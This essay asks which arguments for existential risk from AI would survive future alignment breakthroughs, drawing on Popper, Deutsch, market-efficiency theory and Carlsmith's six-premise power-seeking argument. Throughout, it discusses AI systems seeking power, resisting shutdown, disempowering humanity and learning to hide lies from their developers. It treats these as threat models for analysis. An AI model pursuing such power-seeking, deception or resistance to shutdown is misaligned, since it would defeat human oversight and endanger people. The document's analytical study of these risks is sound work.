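# Which AI risk arguments survive any future progress in alignment research

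## The question, and why future discoveries make it hard

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. Longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, often name AI as the leading source of such risk in this century. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), doubts about the arguments for this view matter beyond computer science because they would make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive causes.

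Most AI risk arguments depend at least partly on the fact that nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI system reliably do what its makers want. Future research might solve that problem. Some writers hold that AI would remain dangerous even then. Whether they are right is a separate question from whether AI is dangerous today.

### The standard argument

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave the argument a widely discussed form in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Its basic thrust, in his summary, is that advanced artificial agents would be very powerful and that, if their objectives were problematic, they might have default incentives to disempower humans. He does not think it needs a sudden "takeoff", meaning an abrupt jump in what AI can do. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates his premises in plainer terms, which reduce to five:

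1. In the not-too-distant future (Carlsmith's date is 2070), developers will build AI systems that perform many important tasks at or above human level, pursue goals consistently over long periods, and are aware of what they are and whether they are still in training.
2. Some of these systems will have goals that differ from what their developers and users intend.
3. Some of the systems with such goals will seek power in order to achieve them.
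4. They will gain enough power to disempower humanity permanently.
5. Permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe.

These premises need different kinds of support. The premise that developers will build such systems is a forecast about engineering and money, and the premise that disempowerment would be a catastrophe is a value judgement. The claim that systems with the wrong goals will seek power rests on general reasoning about what goals require. The premise that their goals will differ from ours rests mainly on the current state of research, in which nobody has a method for giving a very capable system the intended goal and then checking the result. If somebody found such a method and everybody used it, the argument would fail at this second step. The step from seeking power to gaining it is slightly vulnerable in the same way, because it assumes that nobody finds a good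 way to contain a system that seeks power.

### Terms, and the arguments that might survive

From here on, alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Some definitions are wider. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, defines alignment as the challenge of ensuring that AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests. A system that faithfully helps a dictator harm everyone else would meet only the narrow definition. The narrow definition suits the present question better because engineers could conceivably achieve that kind of alignment on their own. "Solved alignment" is then the assumption, made for the sake of argument, that developers can reliably make any AI system pursue the goal they intend.

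Discoveries can be technical or political. A technical discovery is new knowledge about how to build, check or defend against AI systems, such as a training method that reliably instils the intended goal. A political discovery is a new institution, agreement or rule that changes what people and states have reason to do, such as a treaty whose inspectors can detect cheating. An argument can survive one kind of discovery but not the other. Adoption, which means that everyone whose conduct matters actually uses a known solution, is a further step, since a developer who knows how to build a safe system may still decide that it costs too much.

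Several respondents to the survey of experts already locate the danger away from misaligned machines. One of them named as the top misconception about catastrophic risk the idea that it stems from rogue AI, when slow structural harms to society may accumulate instead. Six arguments are candidates for surviving progress in alignment research:

- Impossibility results are proofs that no method can do a stated thing under stated conditions, and some authors infer from them that nobody can ever guarantee that an AI system is aligned.
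- Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation.
- Selection pressure makes the variants that spread fastest more common, whatever anyone intends, and the AI systems that spread fastest need not be the ones that serve people.
- Competition may lead rival developers to spend every gain in safety on moving faster or taking larger risks.
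- The offence-defence balance, which is how cheap it is to attack compared with preventing or absorbing the attack, may favour attackers however good the defenders' AI becomes.
- AI that does exactly what its owners want may still let those owners seize power, or leave most people without influence.

### Popper's argument about future knowledge

The general reason to distrust long-range claims about any of this is older than the field. The philosopher of science Karl Popper gave it in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. By historicism he meant social theories that claim to find scientific laws of historical development and to foretell from them the next stage of history; Marxism was the leading case. Popper had worked out his main criticisms by 1935, but he thought they showed only that historicism was a poor method. In the preface he offered a refutation. Naimisha Forest's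 *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog essay, gives its steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of human history.
4. So there can be no scientific theory of historical development that serves as a basis for prediction.
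5. The basic aim of historicism is therefore misconceived, and historicism collapses.

The argument depends mainly on the second step. Popper argues that if knowledge grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone in 1957 had clearly understood the internet and how it would work, it would no longer have been a future discovery. Popper admitted that this falls short of a logical proof. His proof is in a separate work, *The Open Universe*, which he did not publish until 1982. It concludes that no scientific predictor, whether a human scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. A more intelligent forecaster has the same limit, because it too will have future results that it cannot predict.

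The critic in Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* thinks the second step is true only by definition. Popper defines future knowledge as what people will know later and do not know now, so nobody has it now, but the definition does not show that such knowledge exists. The critic compares this to a professor telling a class that they cannot know the answers to the questions they cannot answer, which is correct but leaves open whether the exam contains any such questions. People can also know some things about the future without knowing everything important in it. At the start of the twentieth century, some people foresaw television without any idea how to make a set.

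The objection looks logically sound, but it weakens the argument less than it seems to. The same critic would bet that things nobody knows now will influence history, because so much past knowledge came as a surprise. The second step therefore still holds as a well-supported generalisation about how inquiry has gone so far. That is enough for AI, because assuming that alignment researchers won't surprise us is risky even without a logical proof that they will.

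Popper limited his argument to predictions whose outcomes the growth of knowledge may influence, and only so far as it may influence them. Social scientists can still test a theory by predicting that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he distinguished conditional predictions ("if X takes place, then Y will take place") from unconditional prophecies ("Y will take place"). Astronomers can prophesy eclipses only because they combine conditional laws with the knowledge that the solar system is isolated, stationary and repetitive, so the conditions will continue to hold. Human society has none of these properties. Popper added that historicists mistake trends for laws, although a trend can reverse as soon as the conditions behind it change.

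An argument about AI that holds whatever anyone discovers would have to be conditional, like the economists' prediction that easy trading profits vanish whatever news arrives. "Nobody can align these systems" is a claim about the present, rather than a conditional or even a trend.

### Deutsch on prediction, prophecy and optimism

The physicist David Deutsch built on Popper's argument to distinguish prediction from prophecy. A prediction, in his sense, follows from a good explanation, which is one that has withstood criticism so far and is hard to vary while still accounting for the facts. The prediction is still a conjecture and may be wrong. A prophecy is a claim to know something that depends on knowledge nobody has yet created.

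His standard example, from his podcast interview with Walker, *Against Bayesianism*, is a forecast of energy production made in 1900. Physicists had only just discovered radioactivity, and nobody knew that it could supply usable energy, so no forecaster could have included nuclear power. Now suppose someone in 1900 had learned by magic that nuclear power was coming. They might have predicted that the world would need far less fossil fuel by the middle of the century, so carbon dioxide would not build up and cause global warming. This forecast would also have failed, because nobody in 1900 could know that an environmental movement would stigmatise nuclear energy.

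The second stage matters more for AI than the first, because in it the technical discovery arrived but a political change held back its adoption. Anyone who infers from "researchers will solve alignment" that "the danger will pass" risks repeating the mistake of the forecaster with the magical tip.

A smaller example has almost the same form as the standard argument's second premise. In a review of Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity*, Berry (2011) recounts that a friend of Deutsch's argued in the 1970s that colour television would split society into those who could afford it and those who could not, because the red phosphor depended on the rare element europium. The phosphor did depend on europium, but the friend wrongly treated this as a permanent limit on colour television because they had not imagined other kinds of colour display, such as the liquid crystals later used in computer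 screens.

Deutsch bases what he calls optimism on the same view of knowledge. He told Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that all evils are due to a lack of knowledge and that people can attain that knowledge by reason and science. In *The Bright Side*, an extract from his book, he argues that if the laws of physics allow something, only not knowing how can stop people from achieving it. Applied to alignment, this means that either some law of nature or mathematics forbids an aligned system of the relevant kind, or there is a way to build one that people have yet to find. Impossibility results deserve separate treatment partly because they are the only arguments on the list that try to show that no such way exists.

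Deutsch says that this kind of optimism explains failure and does not prophesy success. When people try to improve things and fail, he writes, it is "always because we did not know enough, in time". The words "in time" matter because the knowledge people need can come too late. Deutsch illustrates this with an old story about a prisoner who wins a year's reprieve from execution by promising to teach the king's horse to talk. The prisoner may find a conjuring trick that makes the horse seem to talk, or persuade the king to repeal the law he broke. He cannot know today which idea will save him, and he has only a year to find it. Deutsch told Walker that every civilisation before the present technological one was destroyed before it gained the slightly better knowledge of things like hygiene, farming and irrigation that would have saved it.

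It is plausible that a problem is soluble unless a law of nature forbids the solution, and this gives researchers a reason to work on alignment. But it does not support the claim that they will solve it before the deadline, which is a prophecy on Deutsch's own terms.

### How far the argument reaches

If Popper's argument counts against confident pessimism, it also counts against confident optimism. Deutsch accepts that this applies to his own predictions. When Walker reminded him of a passage in his book about humans achieving immortality within the next few lifetimes, Deutsch replied that if he had written that humans would solve the problem within some number of years, that was prophecy and he should not have put it that way. Predicting that researchers will have solved alignment by 2035 is no better justified than predicting that they never will.

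The argument is also of little use for the short run, because it has no time scale. Deutsch notes that astronomers' predictions of Mars's orbit are correct only if nothing intervenes, and people might one day learn how to move the planet and want to do so. But that would take extreme changes in the human condition, so the predictions are good for now. Predictions about the atmosphere are less secure, because human knowledge is already affecting it. The reliability of a prediction therefore depends on how quickly new knowledge could change the thing predicted. Most of the chips, laws and institutions that will matter for AI next year already exist or are being built, and even a brilliant result takes time to reach everyone who needs it. But in AI the short run may be very short. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) leaves open whether the current approach will run into natural limits by the end of the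 decade, and expects the date and level of any plateau to remain hard to predict.

Forecasters also reply that we can estimate the probability of a discovery without knowing what it will contain. A doctor can put the chance of a cure within twenty years at one in three without having the cure, so they argue that Popper's contradiction never arises. Deutsch rejects this reply too. *The Unknowable Future*, from noah's notes, quotes him denying that any good explanation can predict "the outcome, or the probability of an outcome" where new knowledge will significantly affect the course of events.

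In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. As Walker described it to Deutsch, Ord claims only the right order of magnitude, and the figure allows for humanity's responses as risks escalate. Walker asked whether people should use such figures to decide which risks to address. "Basically, absolutely not," said Deutsch, but he made an exception for probabilities that result from good explanations. Astronomers can work out how likely a body from the asteroid belt is to strike the Earth within a thousand years or so. For an object from the Oort cloud, the distant shell of comets around the solar system, or from elsewhere in the galaxy, he thinks the probability cannot be estimated. Deutsch had not read all of Ord's book, but he said that much of it was good argument and good proposals and that some of it was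 lost "behind the mist of prophecy".

The asteroid figure is calculated from celestial mechanics and leaves out human action, while Ord's one in six accounts for human responses, including ones nobody has yet thought of. Deutsch shows that Ord's figure lacks the kind of backing the asteroid figure has, but not that all such estimates are equally worthless. Forecasters can point to their record as evidence on that question.

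Forecasts of AI progress have a poor record. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which professional superforecasters (people with a history of unusually accurate forecasts) predicted AI scores on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), progress exceeded their forecasts, did so again in a follow-up contest for 2023, and exceeded AI experts' forecasts by even more. Better reasoning may not solve this problem either. A study of AI models as forecasters states its result in its title, *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026). When asked for forecasts beyond April 2026, the models in the study largely agreed that AI capabilities would keep rising but differed a good deal over how far.

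Still, a forecaster who keeps missing in the same direction can correct for it, which would be impossible if the forecasts carried no information. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly defends forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work. It grants that AGI forecasters lack shared standards for what counts as evidence, but it considers the questions too important to decision-making to abandon and asks forecasters to be explicit about what they are predicting. That seems right, and it means that probabilities of an alignment solution still have a use. An argument that does not need such a probability would be worth more, because forecasters' errors would not affect it.

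### The Popperian case against AI forecasts

Some of Deutsch's readers go further and use his theory of knowledge to dismiss AI risk itself. A recent example is Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*, by a blogger who used to fear an AI catastrophe. It argues that creating knowledge always depends on the ability to come up with explanations, an all-or-nothing ability that humans have, animals lack, and AI systems do not have yet. According to the post, large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will become superb tools wherever success is easy to score, as in Go, but AGI would be a completely different kind of program. The post describes expecting AGI from more reinforcement learning (training by reward) as closer to a magical invocation than to an argument that AGI is near.

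Deutsch takes much the same position in Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, where he says that he sees no sign of AGI and calls the fear of AI doom a passing fad. But he also argues there that a creative system cannot be an obedient one. A machine built in 1900 that could not think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power, so he thinks a creative machine must be free to think about anything. To choose among lines of research, it must also have values it can change. The psychologist Steven Pinker answered that a machine might need unlimited freedom in what it thinks about but none in what it aims at. If Deutsch is right, alignment cannot be solved for the systems that would matter most, and his argument is meant to hold whatever engineers discover.

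The best reply to the Popperian case uses its own premises. Whether AI systems will come to create explanations depends on what researchers learn about building them, and that is future knowledge, so a Popperian may not prophesy either that AGI will arrive or that it won't. Deep Dish makes a second concession, about danger. It doubts an interlocutor's argument that a person with a supercomputer is already roughly equal to an AGI because both must wait for slow physical experiments. If knowledge grows mainly by conjecture and criticism, a machine that had absorbed every book ever written could think productively for a very long time before it needed an experiment, and far faster than any human. Deep Dish admits to having no ironclad proof that such a machine would be no more dangerous than a human psychopath.

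Mathematical results from 2026 have since contradicted the broadest claim about what AI cannot create. In November, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the model made by his employer, the AI company Anthropic. The community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In December Anthropic posted a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a question about linear operators that had been open for decades. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras, in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), one of the company's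 internal models found the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. Neither result could have been copied from training data. A defender of the claim can answer that success is easy to score in mathematics, and that a proof is not yet an explanatory theory of the world. That narrows the claim to messier subjects, but nobody has explained why machines should fail at those, so taking comfort from what they have not yet invented repeats the europium mistake in the other direction.

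## How market predictions hold whatever is discovered

Economists predict that no public trading rule will keep earning excess profit. A trading rule is an instruction such as "buy the shares that fell most last month", and excess profit is anything above the normal return for the risk taken. Popper's argument doesn't rule out this prediction, even though it covers years whose inventions, wars and elections nobody can foresee, because the prediction is about how traders respond to news rather than what the news will be. Traders have the same reason to trade on news whatever it turns out to be.

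### A share that everyone knows will rise

Suppose a share costs 100 today and everyone knows that it will be worth 110 next week. Interest for the week is 0.1%. A trader can borrow 100, buy the share, sell it next week for 110, repay 100.10 and keep 9.90. Every other trader can do the same, and no owner has reason to sell for 100, so buyers have to offer more. At 105 the trade still earns about 4.90. The price stops rising only near 109.89, where the gain just covers the interest. Because the price rises today, someone who works out tomorrow that the share will be worth 110 will be right but will make no profit.

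*Markets are Anti-Inductive* (Yudkowsky, 2009) illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias that has landed heads nine times in a row. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of heads on the next toss by adding one to the number of heads and two to the number of tosses, which gives 10/11. If coins behaved like share prices, Yudkowsky writes, the odds would probably be back to fifty-fifty by now, because everyone else saw the same nine tosses. As a real example, the Dow Jones index of American shares once tended to fall on Fridays and rise on Mondays, but the effect disappeared after people noticed it and published it.

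A commenter on the post added the useful correction that traders who watch a coin change the price of a contract on it, not the coin itself. If the contract pays a dollar when the coin lands heads, they would bid it up to about 91 cents. The tenth toss would still probably come up heads, but a buyer of the contract could expect no profit. Events can therefore be predictable even when price changes are not.

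### Samuelson's proof

The economist Paul Samuelson turned this reasoning into a theorem. Samuelson, in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (1965, reprinted 2015), started from a fairly general model of random price changes and deduced that the next change is uncorrelated with the earlier ones. A simple version, for a share that pays no dividend, needs only the condition that the bidding in the example brought about. Today's price equals the expected price next period, discounted by the interest rate:

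Pₜ = Eₜ[Pₜ₊₁] / (1 + r)

Here Pₜ is the price now, r is the interest rate for one period, and Eₜ is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by how probable they are given everything public at time t. The rest takes four steps:

1. Multiply both sides by 1 + r. The expected price next period is (1 + r)Pₜ, so investors expect the share to grow at the rate of interest and no faster.
2. Define the surprise as the difference between the next price and that expectation: Sₜ₊₁ = Pₜ₊₁ − (1 + r)Pₜ. By the first step, Eₜ[Sₜ₊₁] = 0.
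3. A trading rule uses public information at time t to choose a number of shares, hₜ, which is negative if the trader bets on a fall. A trader who borrows the purchase money at rate r makes a profit of hₜ × Sₜ₊₁.
4. The trader already knows hₜ at time t, so the expected profit is hₜ × Eₜ[Sₜ₊₁], which is zero.

The last step requires only that the rule depend on public information, so it also covers rules that nobody has thought of yet. Past price changes are public too, so they cannot help forecast the next surprise. Samuelson began with zero expected gain and then allowed a constant average percentage gain per period, which can include interest and a steady reward for risk.

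The theorem still holds when a discovery moves the price a long way. Shares in a drug company, for example, might be worth 150 if a trial succeeds and 90 if it fails. If the chance of success is one in three, they cost 110 today, ignoring interest. The result will add 40 or take away 20, and weighted by their probabilities these moves average zero. If a chemist publishes a finding halfway through the trial that raises the chance of success to one half, the price jumps at once to 120. The result will then add or take away 30 with equal probability, so the remaining moves also average zero. This is true even though nobody foresaw the finding. If traders had foreseen it, the price would have moved sooner.

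The algebra is valid, but it doesn't establish whether real prices meet the condition it starts from. That depends on whether enough traders actually place the bids.

### What happened to published predictors

Finance journals are a good place to check because they publish dated trading rules. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) examines 97 characteristics, such as a company's size or its recent share price, that 80 peer-reviewed studies had found to predict which shares would do better than others. For most of them, McLean and Pontiff calculated the return on a portfolio that bought the fifth of shares the original study favoured and sold short the fifth at the other end. (To sell short is to sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less.) They then compared returns during the years the original study covered, between the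 end of its data and its publication (56 months on average), and after publication.

The gap let them distinguish three explanations. If a pattern was a statistical fluke, the profit should vanish as soon as the original data end. If it was a fair reward for risk, publication should make no difference, because investors who read about the reward would still dislike the risk. If it was a pricing mistake, the profit should shrink once traders read about it.

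The predictors' average monthly return was 0.582% in the years the original studies covered, 0.402% between the end of that data and publication, and 0.264% after publication. Comparing each predictor with its own earlier record, McLean and Pontiff estimated that returns fell by 26% after the data ended and by 58% after publication. They treat the 26% as an upper limit on the part due to flukes, since some traders will have seen the research before it came out, and the remaining 32 percentage points as a lower limit on the effect of publication. After they removed effects common to all the predictors in a given month, returns were still 53% lower after publication. Trading volume in the relevant shares also rose, as did short selling of the shares predicted to do badly.

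The profits did not disappear, however, and the study's evidence against total decay was as strong as its evidence against no decay. The strict prediction therefore failed for these portfolios, at least before trading costs. The weaker claim that exposure erodes profits fit the results much better.

Later studies disagree about how much of the decline publication caused. *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) puts the total decline at about 50%. It attributes roughly 12 percentage points to publication bias (journals favouring results inflated by luck) and the other 38 to a real fall in expected returns. One of its arguments is that bias should show up within months of the end of the original data, but the decline took about ten years to reach its full size.

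*Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, 2022) compares 200 published predictors with predictors found by data mining. The researchers used a computer to search 29,000 accounting ratios, without any theory, for ones that had predicted returns, and matched these to the published predictors over the same original years. After those years, the published predictors kept 53% of their original return and the mined ones 51%. No journal article had reported the mined ratios, so traders who read journals can hardly explain the whole decline. Luck may account for part of both declines, and traders may also find such patterns themselves.

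The timing also fits the market prediction poorly. The kinds of ratio that looked best in data from 1963 to 1980 kept earning undiminished returns, on average, until 2004. Their returns then fell to about 40% of the earlier level, and other researchers have attributed the fall to the internet and to learning from academic papers. The company accounts had been available all along to anyone willing to do the calculation, so a rule evidently isn't public in the relevant sense until people can find and use it easily.

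Newer trading rules seem to lose more of their performance. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* finds that the fall in a rule's risk-adjusted performance grows by five percentage points with each later year of publication, and that the year alone explains 30% of the variation between rules. Investors may now move money into new rules faster, and researchers may also have been fitting their rules more closely to chance patterns in old data. The paper notes that the effect of publication year is compatible with both explanations.

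### Why some profit has to remain

Theory should have led everyone to expect part of the leftover profit. In 1980 Grossman and Stiglitz showed, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, that prices cannot fully reflect information that costs money to obtain. If they did, people who paid for research would do no better than people who simply looked at the price, so everyone would stop paying. Prices would then no longer reflect any research, and paying for it would become profitable again, so neither situation can last.

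Their model shows where the market settles instead. A risky asset has the return u = θ + ε. Traders can learn θ by paying a cost c, and nobody can learn ε. Those who do not pay try to infer θ from the price, but the price also moves with random changes in the supply of the asset, so they cannot tell good news from a temporary shortage. Traders switch between paying and not paying until both groups do equally well. As long as some traders pay and some do not, this happens when

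Var(u | price) / Var(u | θ) = e²ᵃᶜ

where Var is the variance, a measure of how uncertain the return still is, and a is the traders' aversion to risk. If research is free, the ratio is 1, and looking at the price is as good as doing the research. If a × c is 0.05, traders who rely on the price face about 10.5% more variance than those who paid, and this advantage is what repays the researchers. Grossman and Stiglitz call the result an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". More randomness in supply does not change the ratio, because it draws in just enough extra researchers to offset it.

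The amended prediction is therefore that no public rule will keep earning more than it costs to find and use. It still holds whatever the news contains. A discovery that made research cheaper would even strengthen it, since prices in the model become more informative as the cost of research, c, falls.

Traders must also be able to act on what they know. McLean and Pontiff found higher returns in portfolios full of shares that are expensive to bet on, such as those that seldom trade or whose prices swing widely for reasons specific to one company. They also cite Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny's work on professional traders, who mostly use other people's money. Suppose a fund shorts a share at 150 when it is worth 100. If the price first climbs to 200, the fund has a paper loss of 50 a share, and its clients may withdraw their money, forcing it to give up a correct bet before the price falls.

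*Anomalies Across the Globe* (Jacobs and Müller, 2020) followed 241 return patterns in 39 stock markets and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. Investors elsewhere could read the same journals, so ignorance doesn't obviously explain the difference. Jacobs and Müller suggest that barriers to arbitrage (trading that profits from a gap between price and value) may keep markets separate. If they are right, the same knowledge had different effects because investors' ability to trade on it differed between markets.

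### Predicting a pattern without its details

Economists have applied the same approach well beyond share prices. Friedrich Hayek used it to explain what economics in general can do. In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), he argued that a theory of something as complex as an economy refers to a very large number of particular facts. A computer could easily produce a forecast from those facts. The difficulty, which he called "sometimes indeed insoluble", is finding them out. *Friedrich Hayek's The Pretence of Knowledge*, a commentary on the lecture, says that this leaves economists with "pattern predictions" rather than the strong predictions of the physical sciences.

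Hayek's own example was wages and unemployment. Economists can state the conditions under which a market will produce wages at which everyone who wants work finds it. They cannot calculate those wages or how far present wages are from them. Hayek still thought the theory could be refuted. It would be false if the quantity of money stayed constant, wages rose generally, and unemployment did not follow. A pattern prediction can leave out nearly all the details, but it has to rule out some observable outcome.

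Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, showed that market predictions can work even if the people involved do not know what they are doing. He imagined thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads chosen at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict that before long only the travellers on that road will still be moving. If somebody moves the stations to another road, the travellers on that road will keep going instead, although no traveller has changed course.

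Firms can behave in the same way. Suppose wages rise and every businessman says in a survey that he will not adjust his workforce. The firms that already happened to use little labour for each unit of capital now have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive. The average firm ends up using less labour relative to capital, as textbook theory predicts, though no firm decided to. Alchian left out foresight to show that the prediction did not depend on it. He did not believe that real firms are so blind, and he later added imitation and trial and error. The prediction does require firms to differ, because competition can select only from methods that some firm has tried.

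A car that ran without petrol would refute Alchian's prediction about which road travellers will continue on, but no news about a company can refute Samuelson's theorem about its share price. An economist could instead claim only that travellers who run out of fuel will stop. That claim would still be true if such a car were invented, but it would no longer identify a road. The same trade-off applies to arguments about selection among AI systems, where the version that is hardest to refute may also be the least informative.

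### Warnings that people heed

Some predictions fail because people believe them. In the Bible, Jonah announces that Nineveh will be destroyed, the inhabitants repent, and the city survives. A teacher who predicts that a student will fail may frighten the student into studying and passing. Other predictions come true because people believe them, as when a rumour that a bank will collapse makes customers withdraw their money.

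Traders who expected the Dow to rise on Mondays removed that pattern by trading on it. The economists' more general prediction is that traders will remove such patterns, and wider belief in it does not obviously make it false. If everyone believed it so firmly that they stopped looking for mispriced shares, chances to profit would reappear and somebody would start looking again, as in Grossman and Stiglitz's argument.

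A warning that AI will destroy humanity is more like Jonah's warning to Nineveh, because people can make it false by heeding it. Most people who issue the warning hope this will happen. If it does, the warning will look like a false alarm, so a decade without disaster would be weak evidence that it was mistaken. A conditional warning avoids this problem. The claim "If developers deploy very capable systems that they cannot align, they will lose control of them" may be false, but deciding not to deploy the systems would not refute it.

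People are also less likely to respond to a warning about AI than to a mispriced share. A trader who acts on a pricing mistake keeps the profit, whereas a developer who delays a product because of a warning bears the losses while most of the benefit goes to other people. A few well-funded traders can also correct a price even if everyone else ignores the news, but a single developer who ignores a warning might be enough to cause the harm. Some arguments that AI developers will carry on even when they know the danger start from this difference between traders and developers. Those arguments are more like the market prediction than Jonah's, because they are about what people will do once they have the knowledge.

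This structure carries over to AI. The market prediction describes how people respond to discoveries under given incentives. It still holds when new facts emerge, because traders respond to those too, but it may fail under new rules, which can change what traders gain by responding or stop them from responding at all. For example, if a regulator suspended trading in the share at 100, the price would stay at 100 even if everyone knew the share would be worth 110 next week.

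## How to test an argument against discoveries not yet made

An argument about AI may withstand new facts but fall to new rules, or the reverse, so a test should suppose technical and political discoveries separately. The test has five steps:

1. Write the argument as a list of premises that lead to a conclusion.
2. Mark each premise as a theorem, a claim about incentives, an observed trend or a statement of present ignorance.
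3. Assume the most helpful technical discovery anyone could make, and leave institutions as they are. Then start again with the most helpful political discovery and today's technical knowledge.
4. Ask who would have to adopt the discovery, whether they would do so in time, and what alignment tax they would pay. The alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one.
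5. Give a verdict for each discovery. The verdict is "survives" if the conclusion is about as well supported as before, "weakened" if it has lost some support, "defeated" if the argument no longer gives any reason to believe it, and "strengthened" if the discovery makes it more likely.

Marking the premises takes some care, because a premise's wording can hide what kind of claim it is. The first argument in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes the premise that humans "won't figure out" how to make systems whose goals are compatible with human welfare. This is a statement of present ignorance worded as a forecast, since the main evidence for it is that nobody has figured it out yet, and a discovery could make it false at any time. A trend lasts as long as its causes do, and a claim about incentives holds until somebody changes the incentives. Only theorems, such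 as the undecidability results that some researchers apply to AI, are safe from every discovery, and then only where their conditions hold.

The third step should assume a generous discovery, or the argument will survive too easily. For alignment, it should include both a method of giving a system the intended goal and a way to check that the method worked. The check matters because developers who penalise a system for lying may teach it only to avoid lies they would detect, as Carlsmith explains in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*

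Whether a discovery makes any difference can depend on its alignment tax. The much-studied shutdown problem is how to design a capable agent that will let people switch it off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions whether this problem supports the usual arguments for existential risk, but also finds that some proposed technical solutions carry a high alignment tax.

### Carlsmith's six premises

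Carlsmith's own version of the argument has six premises, each of which assumes the earlier ones are true. In 2021 he estimated how likely each was to hold by 2070.

| Premise | Estimate | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| It will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents that make plans and understand how power works | 65% | Observed trend |
| There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | Incentives |
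| Agents that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than agents that do so but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Present ignorance |
| Some deployed agents will seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Incentives and present ignorance |
| Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | Incentives and present ignorance |
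| This would be an existential catastrophe | 95% | Value judgement |

None of the premises is a theorem. The last premise doesn't fit any of the four kinds, and no discovery about AI or institutions would change it much.

Multiplying the estimates gives the probability that all six premises hold:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

This is the 5% that Carlsmith reported. He said he would probably add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that do not fit every premise. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. He considered all of these numbers uncertain. His low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. For anyone who now thinks the first premise is certain, the 2021 total rises to 7.9%.

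Suppose researchers find a cheap and reliable alignment method, and the third premise falls from 40% to 5%:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.05 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0064

The total is now about 0.6%. The remaining 5% allows for the possibility that the method fails on some systems or costs more than expected. Cost matters because the premise compares how hard it is to build two kinds of agent, and it could still hold if a perfectly reliable method doubled the price of every system. The technical verdict is therefore "defeated" if the method is cheap and everyone uses it, and "weakened" if it is expensive enough that some developers avoid it.

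A political discovery affects different premises. An international agreement whose inspectors could catch cheats could reduce the incentive to build dangerous agents, keep more of them out of use, and help governments act together when one caused harm, though it would not make alignment easier at first. If it halved the estimates for incentives, trillion-dollar damage and disempowerment, the total would again be about 0.6%, because halving three factors has the same effect as cutting one to an eighth. The political verdict is "weakened", or "defeated" if the agreement kept dangerous agents out of use permanently.

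Some forecasters already think that what happens after alignment fails matters more than whether it fails. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reports a group of superforecasters' 2023 estimates for Carlsmith's premises. They were more pessimistic than he was about alignment, at 58%, but gave only 25% to trillion-dollar damage, 5% to disempowerment and 1% to catastrophe overall. If they are right, a breakthrough in alignment would remove a risk that people were likely to contain anyway.

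Multiplying the group's figures for the six premises gives about 0.2%, a fifth of their direct estimate. Carlsmith had warned of two distortions that could cause this gap. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and they may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so every extra premise lowers the total. Multiplying the premises is therefore more useful for showing how much an argument depends on one of them than for measuring the risk.

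### Routes that the premises leave out

The 0.6% covers only catastrophes that fit all six premises, so it is not the total chance that AI causes a catastrophe once researchers have solved alignment. Carlsmith left out cases in which AI gives power to the wrong people or misaligned systems cause a catastrophe without seeking power. He calls his figure a lower bound even for power-seeking scenarios, because a system might seek power without meeting his definition of a capable agent, or might escape even though nobody found it attractive to deploy.

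Other papers map more of these routes. *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* separates misaligned power-seeking from cases where AI makes some other existential risk worse. *TASRA* (2023) sorts harms to society mostly by what a technology's creators intended and whether the technology served those intentions, but its first type covers harms for which no single institution is mainly responsible. An alignment method gives each developer control over its own system, which may do little to prevent a harm that arises from many systems together.

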